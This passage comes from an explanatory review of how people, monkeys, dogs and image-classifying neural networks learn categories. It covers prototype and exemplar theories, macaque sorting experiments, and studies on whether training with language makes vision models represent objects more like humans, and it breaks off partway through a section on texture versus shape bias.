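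The order also depends on the categories. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, compared people's use of prototypes and exemplars as they learned. In one experiment, 32 students sorted fourteen nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two groups of seven. Most words shared at least four of six letters with their own group's prototype. For some students, each group contained an exception, which shared five letters with the other group's prototype. Students can learn the exceptions by remembering particular words, but not by relying on prototypes.

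With these fairly large, well-separated groups, the prototype model described people's answers better at first, and the exemplar model slowly caught up. By the end, each student had seen every word 28 times, which gave them plenty of chances to memorise it. With smaller groups that were harder to tell apart, the exemplar model did better almost from the start. Many experiments that had supported exemplar models used about four items per category and tested people only at the end of training. Smith and Minda argued that this made memorising look more general than it is.

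Another possibility is that people can't use exemplars until they can tell them apart. Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, concluded that people use rules for things that are easy to confuse, such as lines of slightly different lengths, and exemplars for things that are distinct. They suggest that learners start with rules, gradually notice features that distinguish the items, and only then store particular items that they can use without the rule. This fits the results for builders and diggers fairly well, since each picture was distinctive and the effect faded when lists of words replaced the pictures.

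Brain scans suggest that people can also have both kinds of memory at once. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman and colleagues (2020) taught 29 adults two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight features. People watched labelled examples without answering, then took a short test, and repeated this four times before a longer final test. The researchers calculated how similar each test animal was to the prototypes and to the examples people had seen, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with each measure.

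During learning, brain activity showed both patterns, but in different regions. Activity varied with similarity to prototypes in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. It varied with similarity to examples in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex further to the side. In the final test, only the prototype pattern remained.

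People's answers changed in a similar way. In the first half of learning, the two models described the answers of 66% of people about equally well. By the final test, the prototype model was clearly better for 66% of people. During learning, people also classified practised animals more accurately than equally typical new ones (83% against 77%), but this advantage was no longer reliable at the end.

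Smith and Minda's students moved from prototypes towards exemplars, while the adults in the scanner moved towards prototypes. The difference may come from the training, because the students answered and were corrected on the same few words hundreds of times, and the adults mostly watched. The adults may still have remembered the examples, even though the scans no longer showed signs that they were using them.

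Practice can also change how people apply a rule they still follow. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) trained people on a rule until they could apply it automatically. Their results suggest that people had automated a link between things that look alike on one feature and a particular response, not the verbal rule itself. A practised adult may therefore give the answers the rule requires without consulting it.

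### What if the features make sense together?

In everyday life, people can usually use what they already know to learn a category, but most of these experiments prevented this by using invented creatures or nonsense words. Treads, thick insulation and a heated windscreen can seem arbitrary until somebody realises that they belong to a vehicle for driving on snow, which makes them easy to learn together. In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Paul Allopenna found that adults learn a category faster when prior knowledge connects its features in this way.

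Brooks and Hannah describe a study from 2000 in which Audrey Kaplan and Murphy tested whether a theme helps because learners concentrate on the features that fit it. If so, learners should have less attention left for the other features. The categories in the study mixed both kinds of feature. The theme helped people learn, and they were no slower to learn the features unrelated to it.

So conceptual information can help adults from the beginning of learning, before they know what the members of a category look like. This is consistent with the evidence that such information starts to matter later in childhood, because adults already know about snow and insulation, while small children may not.

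## Which categories can be learned from images alone?

Adults bring language and years of knowledge to every category they learn, so it's hard to tell how much they could have learned from appearance alone. Monkeys are a useful comparison because their vision is similar to ours but they have no language. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three rhesus macaques 26 sorting tasks, counting variations, then tested people and image classifiers on the same pictures. The monkeys completed about 315,000 trials.

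### Learning a hidden rule

The monkeys used a touchscreen attached to their home cage. When a monkey touched a red dot, a picture and two grey boxes appeared, and the monkey dragged the picture to one of the boxes. The picture then reappeared at the correct box. A correct choice earned juice, and a wrong one led to a pause of a second or two. Dragging took at least half a second, which may have discouraged snap choices.

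The monkeys had to work out each rule from this feedback. A rule usually lasted one to two weeks and then changed without warning, although the new pictures may have helped the monkeys notice.

In the first of these tasks, the monkeys had to sort pictures of animate things, such as monkeys and people, into one box and pictures of inanimate things, such as locks, into the other. The training set was 96 greyscale pictures without backgrounds. The monkeys beat chance on the first day and reached about 90% correct in four to six days, at roughly 760 trials a day. They were nearly always right about typical items but did badly on a coiled snake and on a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. They also did well on 96 new pictures the first time they saw them.

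They learned five more rules about as quickly: natural or artificial, mammal or reptile/amphibian, monkey or other mammal, human or monkey, and tool or electronic device. People worked out the same rules within 20 to 30 trials and then made almost no mistakes.

Great apes can also group animals by biological class. Vonk (2013), in *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla*, showed four orangutans and a gorilla a photograph of, say, a bird, and rewarded them for choosing a different species of bird over an animal from another class. Two orangutans beat chance within 20 trials, while the gorilla needed 140. The apes may have memorised some pairs, since the same thirty photographs were reused. In the first six sessions, two orangutans scored 20 and 33 percentage points higher on repeated pairs than on new ones. These differences weren't statistically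 reliable, but there were too few trials to rule out memorising.

### What had the monkeys learned?

The training pictures may fit more than one rule. *Visual Categorization*, Wang's commentary on the monkey experiments, gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird or fish", but it could also be "flies or swims". Testing the learner with a penguin shows which rule it has picked up, because a penguin goes with the flamingo under the first rule and with the tuna under the second.

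Zhang and colleagues used new pictures in a similar way, removing one cue at a time to see whether the monkeys depended on it.

| New pictures | Rule | Correct | Cue the monkeys didn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Animate or inanimate | 73–88% | Faces and other inner detail |
| Cartoons | Animate or inanimate | 73–88% | Natural textures |
| Close-ups of animals without legs | Animate or inanimate | 73–88% | Legs |
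| Greyscale photographs | Natural or artificial | 81–91% | Colour, such as the green of plants |
| Photographs with distorted texture | Mammal or other animal | 70–80% | Normal fur texture |

The 73–88% range covers the first three sets together. These results show that none of these cues is the whole explanation. But a monkey could still use different cues for different pictures, recognising some animals by their faces and others by their outlines.

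The monkeys' accuracy fell to chance on one set of altered pictures called "texforms", synthetic images that keep the local textures of a photograph but not the recognisable object. People can reliably tell which texforms come from animate things. After seven or eight sessions of training on texforms, two of the three monkeys could sort new ones, so the textures contained useful information that the monkeys hadn't relied on before.

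Another possibility is that the monkeys matched each new picture to a similar one from training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with THINGS, a large database of photographs sorted by type of object. For each of three rules (animate or inanimate, natural or artificial, mammal or other animal), they trained the monkeys on 100 photographs and then showed them about 1,500 to 3,600 new ones, once each. The monkeys got 75% to 93% right. They did about as well on types of object that were not in training as on new photographs of familiar types, though they had trouble with fish in the animate task.

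Two further controls removed the rule. In one, the researchers assigned 96 pictures to the boxes at random, so the monkeys could only memorise them. They did so over several days, but much more slowly than they learned the real rules, so memorising single pictures can't explain how fast they learned those rules. In the other, the researchers assigned whole types of object at random, so that every deer, for example, went in the same box. The monkeys again learned slowly, and they did poorly on new pictures of the same types. This counts against the idea that they sorted new pictures by matching them to old pictures of the same type.

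Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity to individual training pictures can't fully explain the monkeys' choices. That is right if a monkey looks for one close match. But in the exemplar model, a new picture's similarities to all the stored pictures add up, and this can produce the same results. Suppose a monkey has stored pictures of 48 animals, including four deer, and 48 inanimate objects. A new deer has a similarity of 0.5 to each stored deer, 0.2 to each other animal and 0.02 to each object. These values are invented, but they give the following probabilities of choosing the correct box:

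- If all the animals belong in one box, the probability is 10.8/(10.8 + 0.96), or 92%.
- If the 48 stored animals include no deer, it is 9.6/(9.6 + 0.96), or 91%.
- If types of object go to the boxes at random and the other animals are split evenly, it is 6.84/(6.84 + 4.92), or 58%.

So a learner that only compares pictures could do equally well on old and new types of object but still fail when the types are random. The controls show that the monkeys used something many animals have in common, but not whether the monkeys stored a rule, an average animal or many examples.

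It is also uncertain whether monkeys and people sorted the pictures in the same way, as a reviewer of *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* pointed out. Pictures that were harder for monkeys tended to be harder for people, but the correlations were moderate (0.30 to 0.43 on a measure that combined accuracy and speed), which leaves room for quite different strategies. The researchers replied that they will check whether people are slow on the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong, and whether the monkeys' success on new pictures depended on similarity to the training pictures.

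### Can animals learn a simple rule without words?

Photographs differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell whether a learner is sorting them by a rule or by overall similarity. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review experiments with simpler pictures, striped discs that vary only in the width and tilt of the stripes. In one task a single feature decides the category, while in the other the learner has to combine both. The tasks are otherwise equally difficult, because the second is the first with the boundary between categories rotated by 45 degrees.

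Like people, macaques learned the one-feature task better. After getting used to the procedure in an earlier task, they were 90% correct over the first 600 trials with one feature and 67% correct when they had to combine two. Pigeons did equally well on both tasks. According to *Mechanisms of object recognition*, rats don't show the one-feature advantage either.

This is evidence against early versions of the two-system theory, which tied rule learning to verbal hypotheses. Macaques can evidently focus on one feature and ignore another without words for them. But their rules may be less flexible than people's. When people stopped getting feedback after each answer, they could still apply a one-feature rule to unfamiliar discs. In preliminary results from Smith and colleagues, monkeys did much worse at this, perhaps because they lack language or have less working memory.

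### Where looks run out

Zhang and colleagues also looked for rules that the monkeys couldn't learn. The monkeys could tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, even though the researchers had mostly avoided outdoor pictures with sky or trees. They could also sort objects by real size, with things bigger than a chair in one box and smaller things in the other. An object's size in the picture didn't reveal its real size, but big objects, such as furniture and vehicles, tend to look different from small ones, such as spoons and nails, so a monkey could learn this rule without knowing how big anything is.

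Two other rules depended on what people know about objects. One separated things related to fire, such as stoves, cigarettes and fire engines, from things related to water, such as hoses, bathtubs and squirt guns. The researchers left out pictures of fire itself and water itself. The other rule separated objects associated with Western culture, such as crowns, doughnuts and violins, from those associated with Eastern culture, such as lanterns, dumplings and chopsticks.

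By the last day of training, the monkeys got 77% of the fire and water pictures right and 88% of the Western and Eastern ones, close to the 91% they reached with indoor and outdoor scenes. On new pictures, they got only 46% to 64% right for fire and water and were at chance for West and East, while people were almost perfect on both. The monkeys seem to have memorised the category of each Western and Eastern picture, which the training scores alone could not have shown.

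Wang takes the failure as a hint of where vision stops being enough and cultural knowledge is needed, but also asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn these rules. These monkeys had grown up in a laboratory and had presumably never seen a fire engine put out a fire. The human participants were students and staff of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who would know which culture people associate with chopsticks or the Eiffel Tower. A person without that knowledge might do badly too. The results therefore show only that about a hundred pictures and a week of feedback weren't enough for these three monkeys to learn the categories.

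### How did image classifiers do?

Zhang and colleagues gave the networks the same tests, with the same training pictures. They used seven encoders that had already been trained on other images and did not train them further. For each picture, they compressed the encoder's features to 20 numbers and trained a linear readout on the correct answers. They then used the readout to sort the new pictures. This resembles the monkeys' task, because the monkeys already had a trained visual system and had to connect what they saw to two boxes. This method tests whether a simple boundary in the features separates the categories, not whether the network has a concept or follows a rule.

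Networks trained only on images did well with indoor and outdoor scenes and with big and small objects. But they got 53% to 75% right for fire and water and 46% to 60% for West and East, so they had trouble with the same two rules as the monkeys. The better scores for fire and water suggest that those pictures contained some useful visual information after all. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, beat chance on both rules. (It also differs from the other networks in how much data it learned from, so this result doesn't show that language made the difference.)

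Zhang and colleagues then compared all the learners across all the tasks. For each new picture, they scored monkeys and people by how often they were right, and each network by the probability it gave to the correct answer. They calculated the distance between two learners as the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. Monkeys were closest to the networks trained without language, such as AlexNet, while people were closest to the language-supervised models CLIP and SigLIP2.

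The result for people is limited evidence because this measure depends on overall accuracy as well as on which pictures a learner gets wrong. If people are right about all of 100 pictures, a network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 each time is a distance of 1 from them, and a network that gives it 0.7 is a distance of 3. A more accurate network will usually be closer to people, whatever the reason for its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with correlations, which ignore average accuracy, but people made so few mistakes that there was little pattern to correlate. The monkeys made more mistakes, so their resemblance to the vision-only models is better supported.

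### Categories that depend on culture or use

A category can come from human culture and still be visible in an image. In *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017) used small pieces of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh. Each piece was 1% to 2% of a painting, too small to show its subject clearly. Four macaques saw one piece by each painter and had to touch them in a fixed order, such as Dalí, Gérôme, Monet, Van Gogh. The pieces changed on every trial, and random touching would have succeeded less than 5% of the time.

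After long training, the monkeys completed about a third of the trials correctly. Three other macaques managed about half with photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people. Most of the 41 students were nearly perfect with the photographs within 60 trials, but after 200 trials with the paintings they were only about as accurate as the monkeys. Altschul and colleagues suggest that people sort non-verbally when they have no ready names for the categories. That is plausible, but similar scores don't prove a similar method, and the monkeys had practised for thousands of trials.

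A linear readout of AlexNet's features shows that the photographs and paintings contain different visual information. The readout completed 3% of the photograph sequences using the network's first layer and 84% using a late one. For paintings, the figure rose from 1% to 33% by the third layer, but later layers raised it only to 35%. The painters' styles seem to show up in fairly simple patterns, while birds and cats differ in larger shapes that later layers pick up. Chopsticks and dumplings also come from related cultures, but their pictures don't all share a style.

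Animals can also learn categories based on what people do with things, if they see or feel it happen. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* describes an experiment in which owners taught dogs one word for tug toys and another for fetch toys. The toys varied so much in size, shape and colour that the dogs could not tell the two kinds apart by appearance. The owners then played tug or fetch with new toys for a week without naming them. When the owners later asked for one kind, the dogs chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

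Eötvös Loránd University's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025) reports that dogs extended a word to new toys that shared a use but not an appearance. Only seven dogs completed the experiment, and all of them already had an unusual talent for learning the names of toys. They couldn't have categorised a new toy from a photograph, because they had to play with it to find out which kind it was. Everyday objects are usually easier to categorise by sight. The language scientist Elika Bergelson points out in the Scientific American report that cups share a basic shape because that shape is good for holding liquid. A network trained on images can therefore learn to recognise cups without any information about drinking.

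### Does sorting animals require knowing what an animal is?

Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show whether the monkeys had concepts such as "animate" or "mammal". Wang likewise asks whether the monkeys understood what it means to be alive or only separated groups of pictures by visual patterns. The trouble with the roast chicken fits the visual explanation, since a roast chicken still has much of an animal's shape. But one item is weak evidence, and even people might hesitate over whether a roast chicken belongs with animals. A better test would use pictures of objects whose appearance conflicts more clearly with their category, such as a toy horse.

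The results weaken Mandler's suggestion that animals might be too varied for infants to group by appearance alone. Image-trained networks could also learn to separate animate from inanimate things, even though they had never been shown anything moving by itself. They are better evidence than the monkeys that appearance can be enough, because the monkeys were 11 to 13 years old and had spent their lives around people and other monkeys.

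## Does training with language make a vision model's categories more human?

In the comparison of monkeys, people and image classifiers, the networks most similar to people had learned from pictures with text. Language may therefore make a network's categories more like ours, but differences in training data and overall accuracy could also explain the result. To find out what language adds, researchers need better measures of how similar networks are to people, and comparisons between networks that differ in little except whether they learned from language.

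### How do researchers measure likeness to people?

The simplest approach is to ask people which things seem similar. They can rate pairs of pictures for similarity. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes another method, in which people drag pictures around a circular space on a screen to arrange them by how similar they are.

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least with the others. To get a network's answer, researchers compare its features for the three pictures, find the most similar pair and take the remaining picture as the odd one out. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. A widely used set of about 4.7 million such choices covers 1,854 kinds of object from THINGS, the database that also supplied photographs for the monkeys.

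Representational similarity analysis compares all the pairs at once. Researchers make one table of how different each pair of pictures is for people and another for the network, then correlate the two. Suppose people rate the difference between a cat and a dog as 1, a dog and a hammer as 8, and a cat and a hammer as 9. If the network's values for the same pairs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, cat and dog are the closest pair in both tables, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is 0.5. The method also works with patterns of brain activity instead of ratings.

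These measures don't involve learning. Researchers can also test how well a network's features predict each choice a person makes while learning a new category.

### Learning from pictures that never repeat

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), 91 people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. On each of 120 trials, people saw a photograph from THINGS, chose a dinosaur, and found out whether they were right. The dinosaurs' tastes depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the gift was, and each person had to learn about just one of these properties. People did better than chance and improved with practice, although they saw each picture only once.

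In a second task, 82 people chose between two new pictures on each of 60 trials and earned points that depended on one of the same three features.

Demircan and colleagues then tested 86 networks. Before each trial, they trained a linear readout on the features of the pictures a person had already seen, together with the correct answers, and used it to predict the person's next choice. They scored the predictions with

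R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

Here L is the sum of −log(p) over all trials, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of 0.5. A model that gave 0.8 to every choice the person made would score about 0.68. A model scores higher if it predicts people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

CLIP networks took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. Fourteen of them predicted people's category choices better than the features the researchers used to define the categories. But captions often mention metal, food and animals, so these tasks may have suited CLIP particularly well.

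How human-like a network seems also depends on the measure. Networks that predicted learning well tended to match people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.54), which is unsurprising because the categories came from those choices. They also tended to match a separate set of similarity ratings (0.35), but they were less likely to rely on the same parts of an image as people do (−0.48). For this reason, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures broad similarity, fine visual similarity and the use of image regions separately.

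### Captions or more pictures?

Language-supervised models are usually trained on more images than other networks, and on different ones. The CLIP networks in this study were trained on 400 million to 2 billion images, while ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, has just over a million. Across the networks, how well a network predicted people's choices correlated with its number of training images (0.52) and its size (0.48). CLIP's lead could therefore come from its captions, its images or both.

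The published version controls for this by comparing networks of several sizes that Norman Mu and his colleagues had trained on the same set of about 15 million images. Some networks learned to match images with captions, some learned from images alone to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image, and some learned both tasks. At each size, the networks trained only with captions predicted people's behavior better than those trained without them, and the networks trained on both tasks predicted it best.

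So the number of images can't be the whole explanation. However, a caption gives a network information about its image that an altered copy doesn't, and category labels might provide some of the same help. It is also unclear why the captions helped. The networks without captions separated types of object better and had features closer to those that defined the task, and both properties were associated with better predictions among the 86 networks.

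Training with language may make a vision model's categories more human because descriptions already contain much of the structure people see. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), people's similarity judgments of 100 scenes closely resembled their judgments of sentences describing the scenes. A network that learns which captions go with which pictures may pick up this structure from the text.

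Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained one family of networks on 2 billion images alone and another, the CLIP networks, on the same images with their captions. They then connected each trained network to a language model and tested the combination on questions about pictures from 16 benchmarks. The image-only networks kept improving with size, while the CLIP networks mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion adjustable weights. The image-only networks did better on average from 5 billion weights upwards.

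This is strong evidence that an encoder doesn't need captions to be useful. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite it for the broader claim that visual representations trained without language now match language-supervised ones. But Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the networks group things as people do, and an encoder can contain the information needed to answer a question without organising objects in a human way. The image-only networks' training pictures also included plenty of writing, and training on a larger share of such pictures made the networks better at questions about documents and charts.

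### Broad categories and particular objects

A network could match people's broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, but not their finer distinctions, such as which animals are most alike. Representational similarity analysis can miss this mismatch. With twenty categories of equal size, about 95% of pairs contain objects from different categories, so a network that gets only the broad categories right can still score well.

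Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a stricter test with the 1,854 THINGS objects. It is like having two maps of the same cities with the names removed and working out which dot is which from the distances alone. An algorithm looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the difference between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the difference between objects k and l for the network, and Γ_ik is how strongly the algorithm matches object i in the first map with object k in the second. The score is the percentage of objects matched with themselves. Random matching would score about 0.05%.

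The older method had shown only small differences. Correlations were about 0.4 for classifiers and for most networks trained without labels or captions, and about 0.5 for CLIP. On the stricter test, three CLIP networks matched about 20% of objects or more, some classifiers matched about 10%, and the networks trained without labels or captions did no better than chance.

These percentages depend on how well the algorithm searches. When Takahashi and colleagues used the matching with the smallest error, several other CLIP networks and classifiers were also at chance. Most reached about 10% only when the researchers chose the best of 500 attempts, which requires knowing the right answers. Even then, the best network without labels or captions matched 1.46%.

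The networks didn't all learn from the same images, but some comparisons help address this problem. One of the best CLIP networks learned from only 12 million captioned images, while the network that scored 1.46% learned from a billion images without captions. Some networks that first learned from ImageNet without labels went from chance to about 10% after further training on its 1,000 category labels.

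Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is critical for fine matching, and they count category labels as linguistic. But the labels give a classifier none of the words' meaning. The improvement from labels shows that it helps to know how people group pictures, which isn't the same as learning from language. CLIP may score higher because sentences provide something extra, or because it was trained on different pictures.

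Networks trained without labels or captions did find broad categories. The researchers sorted each network's features into clusters, and for most of these networks the clusters matched people's broad categories about as well as classifiers' clusters did. This fits the finding that image-trained networks successfully separate animate from inanimate things.

### What can strokes show about language and vision?

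If language changes how people's brains represent what they see, a network might need to learn from language to represent images as adults do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language modulates vision*, using three networks with the same architecture. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet-50 from images with category labels, and CLIP from images with sentences. They compared the networks with activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

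In four sets of brain scans, CLIP accounted for some activity that the other two networks didn't. Its advantage was mostly in the left hemisphere, where language is usually concentrated. This advantage was about as large in deaf people who use sign language as in hearing people, so it doesn't seem to depend on speech.

CLIP's larger training set could still explain its advantage. Chen and colleagues report that when Wang and colleagues in 2023 compared networks trained on the same images, the advantage shrank and remained mainly near brain areas that respond to bodies and faces.

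The second part of the study largely avoids this problem, because the networks stayed the same and only the brains differed. Thirty-three stroke patients looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. Chen and colleagues measured the condition of the nerve fibres between the left visual region and the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. The more damaged these fibres were, the less the patients' brain activity resembled CLIP's features and the more it resembled MoCo's. After controlling for total damage, the correlations between fibre condition and resemblance were 0.41 for CLIP and −0.50 for MoCo. The corresponding connection on the right showed no such pattern.

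This is the most direct evidence here that language affects the human side of the comparison, but it is a correlation in a small group and appeared for only one of the six language areas tested. Judging the colour of a grey tomato requires remembering what tomatoes look like, so the connection may matter less when people are just looking at things. The researchers also acknowledge that monkeys, which lack language, have much of the same organisation in this part of the brain.

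### Can eight classes work better than a thousand?

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, changed the labels instead of adding captions. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and varied only the number of classes. In one version, they combined three distinctions to make eight classes:

- natural or artificial
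- small enough to hold in a hand, or larger
- indoor or outdoor

The network trained on these eight classes matched the human visual cortex about as well as one trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and it matched people's similarity judgments better. Yet its labels contained at most 3 bits of information per image, compared with about 10 for the 1,000 classes.

For their main experiments, the researchers derived the classes from the features of an existing network. They split the images at the median along the direction in which those features varied most. Repeating this for the next two directions gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A new network trained on eight classes from CLIP matched human similarity judgments better than every ready-made network they tested, including CLIP itself. Networks trained on such broad classes with only 10,000 images still did better than a 1,000-class network trained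 on about a million.

None of the networks in these experiments were trained on sentences, but human concepts could still have entered through the labels. They clearly did for the three distinctions, because a language model assigned each ImageNet category to a class based on its name, and the researchers checked the results. A close-up of a ladybird can fill as much of a picture as a bus, so the label "small" provides information that the object's size in the image doesn't. The network is never given a definition of "small", but it learns from a grouping that reflects human knowledge of size.

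Classes taken from CLIP may reflect what CLIP learned from captions, and classes taken from AlexNet may reflect the human labels in its training. Mehta and Bonner also took classes from DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and report similar trends. This is better evidence that useful broad classes needn't come from human labels or captions, although people still chose which objects to include in ImageNet. The choice of classes does matter, since networks trained on classes based on raw pixels resembled the visual cortex less than an untrained network did.

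The eight-class network's success with similarity judgments may partly reflect the measure. Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis, which gives higher scores to networks with clear broad categories, and training on eight broad classes teaches a network those categories. The eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class one for 82% of individual objects, but each score compares one object with all the others, so broad categories still dominate the result. Mehta and Bonner say that recognising particular kinds of thing must require further learning.

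### Where do networks still differ from people?

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately by asking people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. In some sets the pictures came from very different categories, and in others they all came from the same category. In the rest, people had to notice a boundary between categories. The table compares the networks' choices with the choices most participants made, before and after the networks were trained to be more like people.

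| Type of choice | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(A network can score higher than the agreement among people because it only has to match the majority's choice, while individuals often differ from the majority.)

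Before the extra training, the networks were worst at broad distinctions. One classifier's features for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This fits the finding that training on a few broad classes helps, since a classifier with many narrow classes can succeed without learning that lizards and dogs are both animals.

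Training with language didn't clearly help here. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was the best original network on broad distinctions, ahead of the language-supervised models. Two older Google models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

Training on human judgments helped much more. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a large network to match people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate many more choices for ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks on those. Afterwards, the features for lizards were closer to those for other animals. It is uncertain how far such improvements carry over to other tasks. Demircan and colleagues tested three earlier ways of making networks more human-like, and none consistently improved predictions of how people learn.

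*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) compares the properties that people and an image-trained network use to judge similarity. People relied most on properties related to meaning, such as being an animal, while the network relied most on visual properties. The three networks in the stroke study showed a similar difference. Pairs that only MoCo treated as alike tended to share simple visual features, while pairs that only CLIP treated as alike tended to be related in meaning.

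Models trained with language can also be better at judging appearance. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that handle both text and images to rate the visual similarity of 360 photographs of rocks. The models' ratings generally matched people's ratings better than CLIP's features did, and CLIP's features matched them better than ordinary classifiers' features did. The researchers then used the ratings in an exemplar model to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 gave better predictions than human ratings.

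Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the averages were noisy, which put the human ratings at a disadvantage. The models that rated the rocks also differed from the classifiers in size and training data, and they were told in words to judge visual similarity. Such an instruction can't change a classifier's features, so the comparison doesn't show whether language had improved the rating models' vision or only helped them follow the instruction.

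## Can an image classifier learn a rule from labelled examples?

A network's features can match people's similarity judgments even if it has never learned a particular rule. The most direct test of whether it can learn one is to train it on labelled images and see whether it sorts new ones in line with the rule. The choice of new images matters a lot, because the training images can fit more than one rule, as the flamingo and the tuna did.

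### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose that objects can be red or blue, round or square, and striped or plain. That makes eight possible objects. Each one can be in or out of a category, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories. A learner sees four of the objects and hears that the two red round ones (striped and plain) belong to the category and the two blue square ones don't. The other four objects remain open, so 2⁴ = 16 categories still fit. Four of these follow simple rules that ignore the stripes:

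| Rule | Red square | Blue round object |
|---|---|---|
| Red | in | out |
| Round | out | in |
| Red and round | out | out |
| Red or round | in | in |

A thousand more pictures of red round and blue square objects wouldn't help anyone choose between these rules. Only the new combinations, red square and blue round objects, can do that, and the learner has to sort them without any evidence of which rule is right. Its answers therefore depend on which features it tends to favour because of its design or earlier experience.

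### Six pairs of made-up objects

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared these tendencies in 24 children aged 5 to 7 and a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Both learned invented categories, such as "modis", that depended on size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, they saw six pairs of objects, and one or both objects in each pair belonged to the category. One, three or all six pairs came with labels. For the others, the experimenter just said "Look at these!" The children then picked out the members of the category from twelve new objects.

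The researchers also varied how well the pairs were aligned. When only one object in a pair was a modi, the two differed only in the deciding feature if the pair was well aligned, but in other ways too if it was poorly aligned. When both objects in a poorly aligned pair were modis, they also had the same colour, so a child could reasonably think colour was the deciding feature.

| Deciding feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
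|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | well aligned | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Shape | poorly aligned | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | well aligned | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pattern | poorly aligned | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Size | well aligned | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size | poorly aligned | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

With one label, the children were perfect on shape when the pairs were well aligned, but close to guessing on size when the pairs were poorly aligned. The network was close to guessing in the first case and perfect in the second. Extra labels helped the network with pattern and with well-aligned shapes, but not with poorly aligned shapes. They made no reliable difference to the children overall.

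The children's results fit the shape bias that toddlers show when they learn names, but the comparison with the network is uneven. The network went through the six pairs 200 times, while the children saw each pair once for six seconds. The network also received a tag showing whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, which the children did not get. The network was scored on all the test images, but the children were scored only on how many of the six modis they found, so a child who picked all twelve objects would apparently score 1.00. And with 24 children and six categories each, each figure for children comes from only about eight of them.

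The children had also been looking at objects for years, while Qiu and Leong leave the effects of earlier training on networks for future work. In *Contrasting learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) gave people and already-trained networks three new classes of 3D objects to learn. People often improved on the training images and new images at the same time. The networks improved quickly on the training images, but their accuracy on new images lagged behind. Even so, their accuracy on new images improved in much the same way as people's.

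### Do classifiers still prefer texture to shape?

A network that sorts birds and bats by the brightness of the background is using a shortcut. Texture can be a shortcut too, since a patch of fur or feathers is often enough to identify an animal in a photograph. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test using images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture on 70–80% of trials.

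The usual score for this test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

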